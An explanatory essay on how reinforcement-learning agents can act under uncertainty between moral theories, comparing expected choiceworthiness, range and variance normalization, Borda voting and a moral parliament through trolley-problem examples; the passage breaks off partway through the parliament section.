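# How normalization choices across moral theories shape the behaviour of trained agents

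## Why can an agent not simply add up what different moral theories say?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires. Someone can know what a choice will bring about and still be unsure whether it is right, because they are unsure which moral theory is correct. Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem from the sixteenth century onwards. The modern literature is young. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) counted one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles that treat the subject at length.

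A similar problem arises in machine learning. An engineer who wants an artificial agent to behave ethically, but does not want to rely on a single moral theory, needs a rule for combining several. Many such rules first rescale each theory's scores, a step called normalization, and the choice of rescaling can change what the agent does.

The trolley problem, a thought experiment from a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot, shows why. A runaway trolley is heading for X people on the track. An agent standing near a switch can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one bystander instead. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built a small computer version of the dilemma and gave two moral theories these scores:

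| | Switch (trolley hits 1) | Do nothing (trolley hits X) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Utilitarianism, in this simple form, counts everyone harmed. Deontology judges actions by rules, here a rule against causing harm, so it counts only the harm the agent causes by intervening. When X is greater than 1, the two theories recommend different actions.

Each number in the table is a choiceworthiness score, which measures how strongly a moral theory favours an option. An uncertain agent also has a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and its credences sum to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman treat credences as fixed inputs, which a designer might take from their own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected.

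With scores and credences in hand, the obvious procedure is to multiply and add. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum:

EC(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory. Let p be the credence in utilitarianism, which leaves 1 − p for deontology. Switching scores −1 on both theories, so its sum is −1 whatever p is. The sum for doing nothing is −pX, so the agent should switch when p > 1/X. With five people on the track, it should switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%.

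MEC applies expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, to moral uncertainty, and its defenders see no reason to treat the two differently. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the theory already handles doubt about necessary truths. A bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7 is worth about ten cents to someone who has not worked the digit out. They also imagine a diner who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or what personhood requires. It would be strange if the right choice of dinner depended on which kind of doubt it was.

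MEC also responds to how much is at stake. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who has 60% credence in a view that slightly favours helping family (60 against 40) and 40% credence in a view that hugely favours an effective charity (1,000 against 10). MEC favours the charity, which has an expected value of 424 against 40 for family. The same sensitivity to stakes causes a problem called fanaticism, in which a theory the agent barely believes controls the decision because it assigns enormous stakes to the choice.

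### Where the numbers come from

All of this assumes that moral theories come with scores, but few do. The scores are usually derived using a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a theory ranks every option, including gambles between options, and the ranking obeys certain consistency axioms, then the options can be scored so that the theory always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. The theory's preferences between gambles determine the relative distances between scores. For example, if a theory ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's score is exactly halfway between the other two.

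The method also works for non-utilitarian theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, a rule against killing that gives way only when a thousand lives are at stake amounts to scoring a killing as a thousand times worse than letting someone die. Even an absolute ban can take this form if the value of saving lives levels off. If the total value of lives saved can never exceed 100, no number of them will outweigh a score of −1,000 for killing an innocent person.

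Some theories may only rank options, with no distances between them. A purely ordinal theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not represent the bombing as much worse than the other two. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that such theories deserve any credence. Ecoffet and Lehman consider only theories with meaningful distances, but the difficulty discussed here arises even for those.

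The ranking settles only the ratios between differences. If W represents a theory, then so does kW + c, for any positive k and any c. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, and neither is more accurate. This freedom is harmless within one theory but a serious problem across theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging the scores to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

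Only half of that freedom does the damage. Adding a constant c to one theory's scores adds the same amount, Cᵢc, to every option's sum, so the order of the options stays as it was. Multiplying a theory's scores by k is another matter, since it has the same effect on the comparison as multiplying the agent's credence in that theory by k. Apply this to the trolley. If deontology's scores are k times those in the table, the agent should switch only when

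p > k / (X − 1 + k)

The right-hand side is close to 0 when k is very small and close to 1 when k is very large. So for any X above 1 and any credence strictly between 0 and 1, MEC recommends switching for some values of k and doing nothing for others. All these values represent the same deontological preferences. Without a way to fix k, the credence-weighted sum has no definite value and MEC gives no recommendation.

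### What a change of unit does to a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, it takes an action in its current state, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. A Q-value is the total future reward that an action brings on average, given how the agent will act afterwards.

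Ecoffet and Lehman turn a moral theory into a reward function by scoring each step, so that Wᵢ(s, a, s′) is the choiceworthiness, on theory i, of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. For utilitarianism this is minus the number of people harmed. The translation changes the philosophical problem somewhat. Philosophers usually let theories rank whole outcomes, whereas a learning agent picks small moves, such as one square to the left, whose moral significance shows up only later. Q-values carry the later consequences back to the earlier move. MEC itself is then easy to implement, because the credence-weighted sum of the theories' rewards is a single reward, and ordinary training methods can maximize it:

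R(s, a, s′) = C₁W₁(s, a, s′) + … + CₙWₙ(s, a, s′)

In the grid version of the trolley problem, the trolley advances at each time step and the agent can move up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns towards the bystander. Ecoffet and Lehman trained the agent for 10 million steps, drawing a new X between 1 and 10 for each episode. They then recorded its decision at 300 credence splits and 300 values of X.

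To test MEC they kept utilitarianism as it was and wrote deontology in two ways. One gave switching a score of −1, as in the table above. The other, "boosted" version gave it −10. Doing nothing scored 0 in both, so the two versions have identical preferences. The trained agents nevertheless behaved very differently. The scores imply these tipping points, as the credence in utilitarianism above which MEC favours switching:

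| People on the track (X) | Deontology as written | Deontology × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |

An agent with its credence split evenly would switch for more than two people under the first version, but would need more than eleven under the second. The experiment never involved that many, so under the second version the agent would never switch. Ecoffet and Lehman used a toy environment and one training run per variant, but these limits matter less than usual because the arithmetic predicts the shift and the agent only had to learn it. They also trained an agent with variance normalization, which rescales the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance across options. That agent made the same decisions under both versions.

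A designer who writes reward functions by hand chooses a value for the scaling factor k, whether they mean to or not. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, one theory is measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", so the second gets a million times the weight it should.

The boosted version and the original rank every choice and every gamble the same way. The boosted version may still be a different theory, one on which causing harm is ten times more serious, but that difference could only show up in a comparison with some other theory. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any facts about how serious harm is on one theory compared with another.

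### Can anything fix the exchange rate?

An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how a difference in value on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. James Hudson and Edward Gracely were early sceptics about such claims, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman were later ones. Makins separates two worries that are often conflated. The first is that "choiceworthiness" may mean different things in different theories, so there is no common quantity to measure. The second is that even where it means the same thing, neither theory provides a way to convert between their scales.

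Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* presents the sceptic's case before answering it. Suppose an agent is split evenly between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, and could kill one person to save several. If someone proposes that saving seven lives would justify the killing, the sceptic asks what could make seven correct rather than six or twelve. In the trolley problem with even credences, the break-even number of lives saved is X = k + 1, where k is the weight the ban gives to the killing, measured in utilitarian lives. A threshold of seven therefore requires k = 6, and neither theory contains that number.

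Closely related theories can be just as hard to compare. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. It could give benefits to the well-off the same weight as utilitarianism does and benefits to the badly off more, or it could match utilitarianism on the badly off and give benefits to the well-off less. MacAskill and colleagues see no principled way to decide between these readings.

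MacAskill and colleagues still reject general scepticism about comparing moral theories, because some comparisons look obvious. Consider two forms of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count. Since both treat humans identically, it seems natural to conclude that saving a human life matters equally on each. People make similar comparisons between each other's views, as when they say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination. A sceptic can reply that such remarks report only where an act falls in each person's ranking of wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rankings alone could not explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken because of a modest doubt about whether eating it is permissible. This answer has force against the view that comparisons never make sense, but it does little to show that utilitarianism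 and deontology can be compared, since they differ in far more than whom they count.

Several philosophers have tried to explain what grounds the comparisons that do hold. Jacob Ross proposed finding a pair of options whose relative value the theories do not dispute and using that gap as the common unit. Ross also suggested working backwards to the comparisons from firm judgments about what an uncertain person should do. Andrew Sepielli looked for places where two theories agree on the ratio between differences, and inferred that they agree on the differences too. But two theories can agree on several such ratios that imply conflicting exchange rates, and Sepielli gave up the proposal.

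Tarsney compares moral theories through the content they share. In the example, Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. Her credence is p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in a theory that values both. Both theories value pleasure, so it serves as the common measure. A hedon is a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty that the second theory counts as equal to one hedon. The expected value of an option is then its hedons plus (1 − p) times its aesthetons. The method fails if the two theories rest on different accounts of what value is, because a hedon then need not be worth the same on both.

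In the trolley problem, utilitarianism and deontology both give switching a −1, but utilitarianism's score measures a harm suffered, while deontology's measures the agent's part in causing it. Using harm in place of pleasure as the common unit therefore requires stipulating that the two scores are equal. Tarsney concedes that theories this far apart may not be comparable.

Constructivists hold that comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about what to do when unsure, and are not facts independent of anyone's uncertainty. On this view, the exchange rate between theories is derived from the verdict about what to do. Ecoffet and Lehman mention a research programme with a similar structure, in which human experts would say what the agent should do in various uncertain cases and designers would infer a common scale from the answers. This would give an engineer a usable k, but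 whether it was the right one would depend on how far the experts' judgments deserve trust.

Jennifer Rose Carr argued in 2020 for leaving theories out of the calculation altogether. On Carr's approach, the agent assigns credences directly to hypotheses about how choiceworthy an option really is, whichever theory is true, and takes the average. This removes the need to compare theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that value comparisons still need justification even when they are not comparisons between theories, though it also proposes a way to put Carr's method into practice. The trolley case supports the reply, because an agent using Carr's method still needs credences about how bad it is to cause one death relative to allowing five, and k is part of those credences.

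Makins proposes that the agent ask how much it would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to that option. One agent's desires can share a scale even when the theories do not. An artificial agent has no desires before training that could supply this scale, so presumably the designer's desires would have to be used instead.

### Acting on one theory alone

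The simplest way to avoid the problem is to follow only the theory with the highest credence, so that no scores need to be added. Gracely recommended this rule, known as "my favourite theory", and Gustafsson and Torpman defend a refined version. For a learning agent, it means training on one reward function. The value of k then has no effect, because multiplying a theory's scores by ten does not change which option scores highest.

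The drawback is that X, the number of people in the trolley's path, also no longer affects the decision. An agent with 51% credence in deontology will never switch, whether the trolley is about to hit two people or two thousand. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as reckless because a slight edge in credence overrides any difference in the stakes.

They also raise an objection about how to count theories. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, and then notices that its utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, each with 30%. The rival is now the favourite and the decision flips, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. But that standard splits theories very finely. An agent nearly certain of prioritarianism,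 but unsure of its exact formula, might have 1% credence in each of 98 versions and 2% in utilitarianism. It would then follow utilitarianism even if all 98 versions ranked another option higher.

Under the rule that MacAskill and colleagues call "my favourite option", an agent chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Its choice no longer depends on how the theories are counted, but it still takes no account of how wrong the other options might be.

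As a compromise, Gustafsson has since suggested grouping together the theories whose scores can be compared, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) within each group, and following the group with the most credence. Ecoffet and Lehman also use MEC to merge comparable theories into one "virtual" theory, but they then look for a way to give each remaining theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its scores use.

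## How do range and variance normalization put theories on one scale?

Statistical normalization methods set the exchange rate between theories by looking at how widely each theory's scores vary. The agent divides each theory's scores by a measure of their spread and applies MEC to the results, choosing the option with the highest value of

C₁W₁(a)/s₁ + C₂W₂(a)/s₂ + … + CₙWₙ(a)/sₙ

Here sᵢ is the spread of theory i's scores. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so the choice stays the same. The designer has to pick a definition of spread instead of the scaling factor k.

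Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization in 2000 under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". It treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Economists apply the same device to people's preferences and call it the zero-one rule. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gave a chapter to variance normalization, calling it "variance voting". Later Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compared six methods. For a theory that gives scores W(a) to m options, these are the spreads they use:

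- Range: max W − min W
- Max-mean: max W − mean W
- Mean-min: mean W − min W
- Variance: √[(1/m) Σ (W(a) − mean W)²], which is the standard deviation
- Mean absolute deviation from the median (MADAM): (1/m) Σ |W(a) − median W|
- Mean absolute difference (MD): (1/m²) Σ |W(a) − W(b)|, summed over all pairs of options

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every theory a variance of 1, which is where the fourth method gets its name. A theory that scores all options alike has zero spread, and dividing by zero is undefined. All six methods leave that theory's scores unchanged, and it has no effect on the choice.

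### A trolley problem with three options

Ecoffet and Lehman also built a trolley problem with a possible compromise. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him. It can switch the trolley onto a side track where two people are standing, or it can do nothing and let the trolley hit X people.

| | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
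| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under deontology, pushing the man is much worse than redirecting the trolley. When X is above 2, the best option under each theory is the worst under the other, and redirecting the trolley ranks in between under both.

With X = 5, the two theories have the same spread on every definition, because each has a gap of 1 between its best and middle options and a gap of 3 between its middle and worst. Let p again be the credence in utilitarianism. Switching beats doing nothing when 3p > 1 − p, and it beats pushing when 3(1 − p) > p. The agent therefore switches when p is between 25% and 75%.

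With X = 10, utilitarianism's range grows to 9 while deontology's stays at 4. Under range normalization, switching instead of doing nothing gains 8/9 on utilitarianism and loses 1/4 on deontology, so it is worthwhile when p is above 22%. Switching instead of pushing loses 1/9 on utilitarianism and gains 3/4 on deontology, so it is worthwhile when p is below 87%. The standard deviations are 4.03 and 1.70, and variance normalization gives almost the same band:

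| Method (X = 10) | Utilitarian spread ÷ deontological spread | Agent switches when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | – | 11% and 75% |
| Max-mean | 2.00 | 20% and 86% |
| Range, MADAM and MD | 2.25 | 22% and 87% |
| Variance | 2.37 | 23% and 88% |
| Mean-min | 2.43 | 23% and 88% |

Range, MADAM and MD share a row because they always agree when there are three equally weighted options. In that case, range and variance can set different exchange rates between two theories, but the rates never differ by more than about 15%. In a dilemma this small, the decision to normalize matters far more than the choice of method.

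### Is the choice of spread arbitrary?

With more options the methods can differ a great deal, and critics have asked what could justify choosing one over another. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the zero-one rule has alternatives that look just as fair, such as giving each person's worst option a 0 and making the scores of all options add up to 1. With a fixed number of options, this is mean-min normalization. Andrew Sepielli made the same complaint about Lockhart's principle in 2013, asking why one should equalize the maximum and minimum and not the maximum and the mean. Both meant to show that the range was an arbitrary choice, not to recommend the alternative.

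Lockhart defended range normalization as a form of fair competition, comparing it to an election that counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree with this idea of fairness but think it does not support range normalization. They call it the principle of equal say, under which two theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions.

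Their example of what happens without it is a choice between average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which aims for the highest sum. Suppose the two agree about the stakes in a world with one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then enormous on the total view and tiny on the average view, so total utilitarianism determines nearly every choice, even for an agent who thinks the average view is much more likely. If we assume instead that they agree about the stakes in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every choice.

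Equal say rules out max-mean and mean-min. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 0 and one at −10, while a mirror-image theory scores nine at 0 and one at +10. Neither theory seems to deserve more influence. But the gap between maximum and mean is 1 for the theory with the very bad option and 9 for the theory with the very good one, so max-mean gives the first theory nine times the weight of the second. Mean-min does the reverse. The other four methods give the two theories equal weight.

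The case against range normalization concerns theories that sort options into two classes, such as permitted and forbidden. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

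A smaller example shows how far the methods diverge. Suppose there are 100 options. A two-level theory scores half of them 1 and half of them 0. An outlier theory scores 49 of them 1, another 49 −1, and the last two 100 and −100. The agent has equal credence in both and faces an ordinary choice between two options, on which the theories disagree. The gap is 1 on the two-level theory and 2 on the outlier theory. After normalization, the two-level theory outweighs the outlier theory by this much:

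| Method | Weight of the two-level theory relative to the outlier theory |
|---|---|
| Range | 100 to 1 |
| Variance | 14 to 1 |
| MD | 5 to 1 |
| MADAM | 3 to 1 |

Sophie's case is a good objection to range normalization, and it can also apply to variance normalization. Variance does much better, but the absolutist view, which has only two levels, still easily outweighs the utilitarian one unless extreme outcomes are very rare. Suppose the family has four members, each life counts as one unit, and the ban forbids half of all options. On the absolutist view, lying is then two standard deviations worse than not lying. With 1% credence in that view, Sophie may lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 200 lives. Since those scores run to ten billion in each direction, she may lie only if fewer than about one in two million billion of the options considered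 are at the extremes.

### Measuring influence as distance

Examples like these cannot settle the choice between variance, MADAM and MD, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their intuitions no longer help at this point. In their main argument, they therefore try to define equal say precisely, in two ways.

One definition of equal say is geometric and goes back to an unpublished paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt. It treats a theory's scores as coordinates, so in the three-option trolley problem each theory is a point in three-dimensional space. Theories that give every option the same score have no influence on any decision, and they form a straight line through the space. Shrinking a theory's scores moves its point towards that line and reduces its influence, so distance from the line can measure influence. Theories then have equal say when they are rescaled to be equally far from the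 line.

For ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest uniform theory is the one that gives every option the theory's mean score. The distance to it is

√[Σ (W(a) − mean W)²]

This distance is the standard deviation multiplied by √m. Since m is the same for every theory, equalizing the distances equalizes the variances. Subtracting each theory's mean doesn't affect the choice, and the agent is then comparing theories by their z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities measured on different scales.

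Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods. These are the results for the trolley problem with X = 10:

| How distance is measured | Score of the nearest uniform theory | Distance for utilitarianism | Distance for deontology | Method supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Mean | 6.98 | 2.94 | Variance |
| Sum of the differences over all options | Median | 9 | 4 | MADAM |
| Largest difference on any one option | Midpoint of best and worst | 4.5 | 2 | Range |

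MacAskill and colleagues present only the straight-line version and conclude that variance is the unique answer. In their article, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues more cautiously say that straight-line distance is not obviously correct and that an infinite family of other distances remains possible. Straight-line distance has the advantage of treating all directions in the space equally. That is a natural requirement in physical space, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. But here each axis is an option, so rotating the axes would blend the scores of different options. It is unclear why a measure of moral influence should be unaffected by that.

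### Measuring influence as voting power

The other definition is based on voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. The agent gives each theory a credence instead of a single vote, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider what happens when the agent's credence in a theory rises by a tiny amount.

Suppose the theory scores option A above option B by a gap g, but the agent's other credences together slightly favour B. Giving the theory a small extra credence ε changes the choice to A only if B's lead is smaller than about εg. For small ε, the probability of this is proportional to g. Summing the gaps over all pairs of options gives a quantity proportional to MD, so giving each theory the same chance of being decisive requires MD normalization.

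But theories also differ on how much a given decision matters. Under utilitarianism, a choice about a pinprick matters much less than a choice about a million deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that voting power should reflect this, so they multiply a theory's probability of tipping the choice by the gain from tipping it. Both are proportional to the gap g, so their product is proportional to g². The average squared gap over all pairs is twice the variance, so equal voting power by this measure requires variance normalization.

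In the trolley problem with X = 10, utilitarianism's gaps are 1, 8 and 9, which add up to 18. Deontology's are 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. The ratio of these sums, 2.25, is the exchange rate under MD. The squared gaps add up to 146 and 26, and the square root of their ratio, 2.37, is the exchange rate under variance normalization.

The variance result needs a further condition, because a gain has to be measured in some unit and the choice of unit is in dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the agent to measure gains with the same normalized scores it uses to make decisions. They prove that variance normalization is the only method that meets this condition and gives every theory the same expected gain.

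Both proofs also assume near-total ignorance about the agent. Before anything is known about its credences, every option is equally likely to rank highest, and the combined scores vary smoothly over all possible values. The chance that an option is available must not depend on which other options are available. A technical condition also keeps the averages finite. A designer usually knows much more than this. An agent trained on the trolley problem has two known theories that always oppose each other, and pushing and switching are always available together. Equal say in this sense is an average over agents with many different credences, so it does not guarantee that the theories have equal influence within any particular agent.

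Variance is the only method that both definitions support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best of the six. This answers much of the objection that the choice of method is arbitrary, since mean-min and max-mean fit neither definition. But some choices remain, because someone who prefers a different measure of distance, or who counts only the chance of being decisive, will end up with range, MADAM or MD.

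### One decision or all of them

The trolley calculations above normalized each theory over the three available options. This is narrow normalization, which Lockhart proposed. Broad normalization sets each theory's scale once, using the average spread over all the decisions the agent might face.

Suppose the agent expects to face the trolley problem with X = 5 and X = 10 equally often. Utilitarianism's variance is 2.9 in one case and 16.2 in the other, so broad normalization uses the average, 9.6. Deontology's variance is 2.9 in both. The agent now switches at these credences in utilitarianism:

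| | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow variance normalization | 25% to 75% | 23% to 88% |
| Broad variance normalization | 38% to 85% | 19% to 85% |

Under broad normalization, doubling the number of people in danger halves the credence needed to switch instead of doing nothing. Under narrow normalization, the threshold hardly moves, because the larger range of utilitarian scores offsets most of the increase in stakes. It would stay above 21% even with a million people on the track. Narrow normalization also raises the threshold for pushing from 75% to 88%, although X has no effect on the harm done by pushing or switching.

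Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad normalization mainly because it lets a decision matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, and narrow normalization removes that difference. They also prove that every narrow method can give an agent cyclic preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C.

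Broad normalization is hard to apply. To place an option on the common scale, an agent has to know roughly where that option falls among all the options the agent could ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they are describing what makes a choice correct and do not claim that people could follow the rule in practice. In a work published the same year, MacAskill and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, give the difficulty more weight and tentatively prefer narrow normalization.

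The practical objection is weaker for an artificial agent, because a designer can estimate the average spread by simulation. Ecoffet and Lehman's training algorithm, Variance-SARSA, does this by averaging the variance over the states the agent visits.

Broad normalization also requires a weight for each possible option in the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest taking these weights from the agent's prior, meaning its degrees of belief before it has any evidence. If the weights came from its current beliefs, the exchange rate between theories would shift whenever the agent learned what choices it was likely to face. The agent might then choose an option knowing that it would regret the choice after the rate changed. Using a prior keeps each agent's exchange rate fixed, though different agents may have different rates.

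Weighting the options also helps with theories that have no best or worst option. On total utilitarianism, adding a happy person always makes the world better and adding a miserable one always makes it worse, so the theory has no finite range. Sepielli objected that Lockhart's principle cannot handle such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the variance can be finite even when the range is not, as long as extreme options have little enough weight. For example, if options with a score of 1 have half of the weight, those with a score of 2 a quarter, those with 3 an eighth and so on, there is no highest score but the variance is 2. If the scores were 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same weights, the variance would be infinite and variance normalization would fail too.

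### Theories that only rank options

Neither range nor variance normalization works for a theory that only ranks options, because both require the sizes of the gaps between them. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics may be such a theory. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may not make sense to ask which gap is larger.

For such theories they recommend the Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total.

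In one of their cases, a judge called Julia is confident that a murder defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if he is acquitted. Julia can convict, order a retrial or acquit, and has credence in three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

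Following the favourite theory means convicting an innocent man. The other two theories, which together hold 65% of the credence, rank that option last. The Borda totals are −0.60 for convicting, 0.68 for a retrial and −0.08 for acquitting. A retrial wins because every theory ranks it first or second.

Most specialists in voting theory prefer Condorcet methods, which always elect an option if it would beat each of the others head to head. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because raising one's credence in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander, Jane, has four options and some credence in each of five theories. One Condorcet method, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, initially selects option D. New arguments then raise Jane's credence in the fifth theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and the method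 selects B, which that theory ranks below D. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that all Condorcet methods have this defect. In Jane's case, the Borda count instead moves from A to D, which the fifth theory ranks higher.

The Borda count is a poor choice when theories do provide distances between options. In the trolley problem, switching is in the middle of both rankings, so its Borda total is always 0. Pushing has a total of 4p − 2 and doing nothing has 2 − 4p, so the agent pushes when p is above 50% and does nothing when p is below 50%. Switching can only tie with the other options, at p = 50%, even though it is much closer to the best option than to the worst under each theory when X = 5.

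An agent may have credence both in theories that only rank options and in theories that also give distances between them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating the Borda scores of a ranking-only theory as ordinary scores and rescaling them to the same variance as the other theories' scores. Their endorsement is "very tentative", partly because Borda scores do not represent real distances. They reject combining the theories with distances first and adding the others afterwards, because a theory's position can then get worse when the agent's credence in it goes up.

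### Is equal say the right aim?

Sepielli also questioned the goal itself, on the grounds that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an accurate agent should represent it that way, even if other theories then outweigh it.

The strength of this objection depends on what normalization is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several purposes. One is to reveal how the theories really compare, in which case fairness seems irrelevant, though the three of them disagree about this. Another is to depart deliberately from the true comparison to prevent fanaticism. The parallel in economics is the "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that adding up everyone's utility would always favour them. A third, for cases where there may be no true comparison, is to give an agent that has to act a scale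 that does not favour one theory. Giving theories equal say makes sense for the last two purposes.

MacAskill and colleagues defend variance normalization only for theories that cannot be compared. Two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count show why. If human and animal welfare vary independently and to the same degree across options, including animals raises the standard deviation of the theory's scores by a factor of √2. Variance normalization would then give a human life only 71% as much weight in the version that includes animals as in the other, even though the two versions agree about humans.

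To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues keep comparable theories on their shared scale and normalize them together as a group. The designer therefore has to decide which theories are comparable before normalizing them, and can't determine this from any statistic of the scores.

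## How do bargaining and parliamentary voting decide without a common scale?

Normalization puts the scores of different moral theories on a common scale so that they can be added up. Bargaining can reach a decision without one. A buyer and a seller can agree on a price without working out which of them gains more, because each only has to compare the deal with no deal. Several philosophers have proposed treating an agent's moral theories as parties negotiating in this way over what the agent will do.

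### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom described an imaginary parliament, an idea he was developing with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. A small delegation can still win on the issues its theory ranks highest by giving up votes on others. For example, an agent with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly for itself but might donate part of its income to research on existential risks.

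Under ordinary majority voting this deal would never happen, because the egoist delegates hold 90 of the 100 votes and would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that the parliament picks an action at random, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes then give an action a 10% chance of being picked, so the majority has a reason to bargain for them. In reality the parliament always takes the action with the most votes, so the agent avoids the drawbacks of acting at random.

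Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turned the sketch into a procedure. They call the voting rule that the delegates believe in proportional chances voting:

1. The agent gives each theory seats in proportion to its credence, for example one seat per percentage point.
2. The delegates negotiate. They may propose new options, agree to support a compromise, or trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another.
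3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. Each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.
5. The delegates bargain and vote as if step 4 decided the matter, but the agent takes the option with the most votes.

In the three-option trolley problem with X = 10, pushing the man, switching and doing nothing score −1, −2 and −10 on utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 on deontology. If 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 deontological ones do not negotiate, they expect a 60% chance of pushing and a 40% chance of doing nothing, which gives expected scores of −4.6 on utilitarianism and −2.4 on deontology. Switching scores higher on both, at −2 and −1, so all 100 delegates have reason to vote for it. Under majority voting, the utilitarian delegates would have chosen pushing.

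The trick can also mislead the delegates. With 95 utilitarian delegates, the expected lottery is worth −1.45 on utilitarianism, so those delegates would not agree to a unanimous vote for switching. But both sides would prefer a deal in which 70 delegates vote to push and 30 vote to switch. The agent would then push, because pushing has the most votes, and the deontological delegates would not get the 30% chance of switching they had bargained for.

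Without negotiation, proportional chances voting becomes random dictatorship, in which the agent picks one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, and takes the theory's favourite option. The agent therefore never chooses a compromise that is no theory's favourite. In the trolley problem, it pushes with probability p, its credence in utilitarianism, and does nothing with probability 1 − p. It never switches, even though both theories may rank switching above this lottery.

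Newberry and Ord also apply the parliament to a case about dinner. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry:

| Theory | Credence | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate welfare also counts | 30% | Linguine |
| All animal welfare counts | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine, curry |

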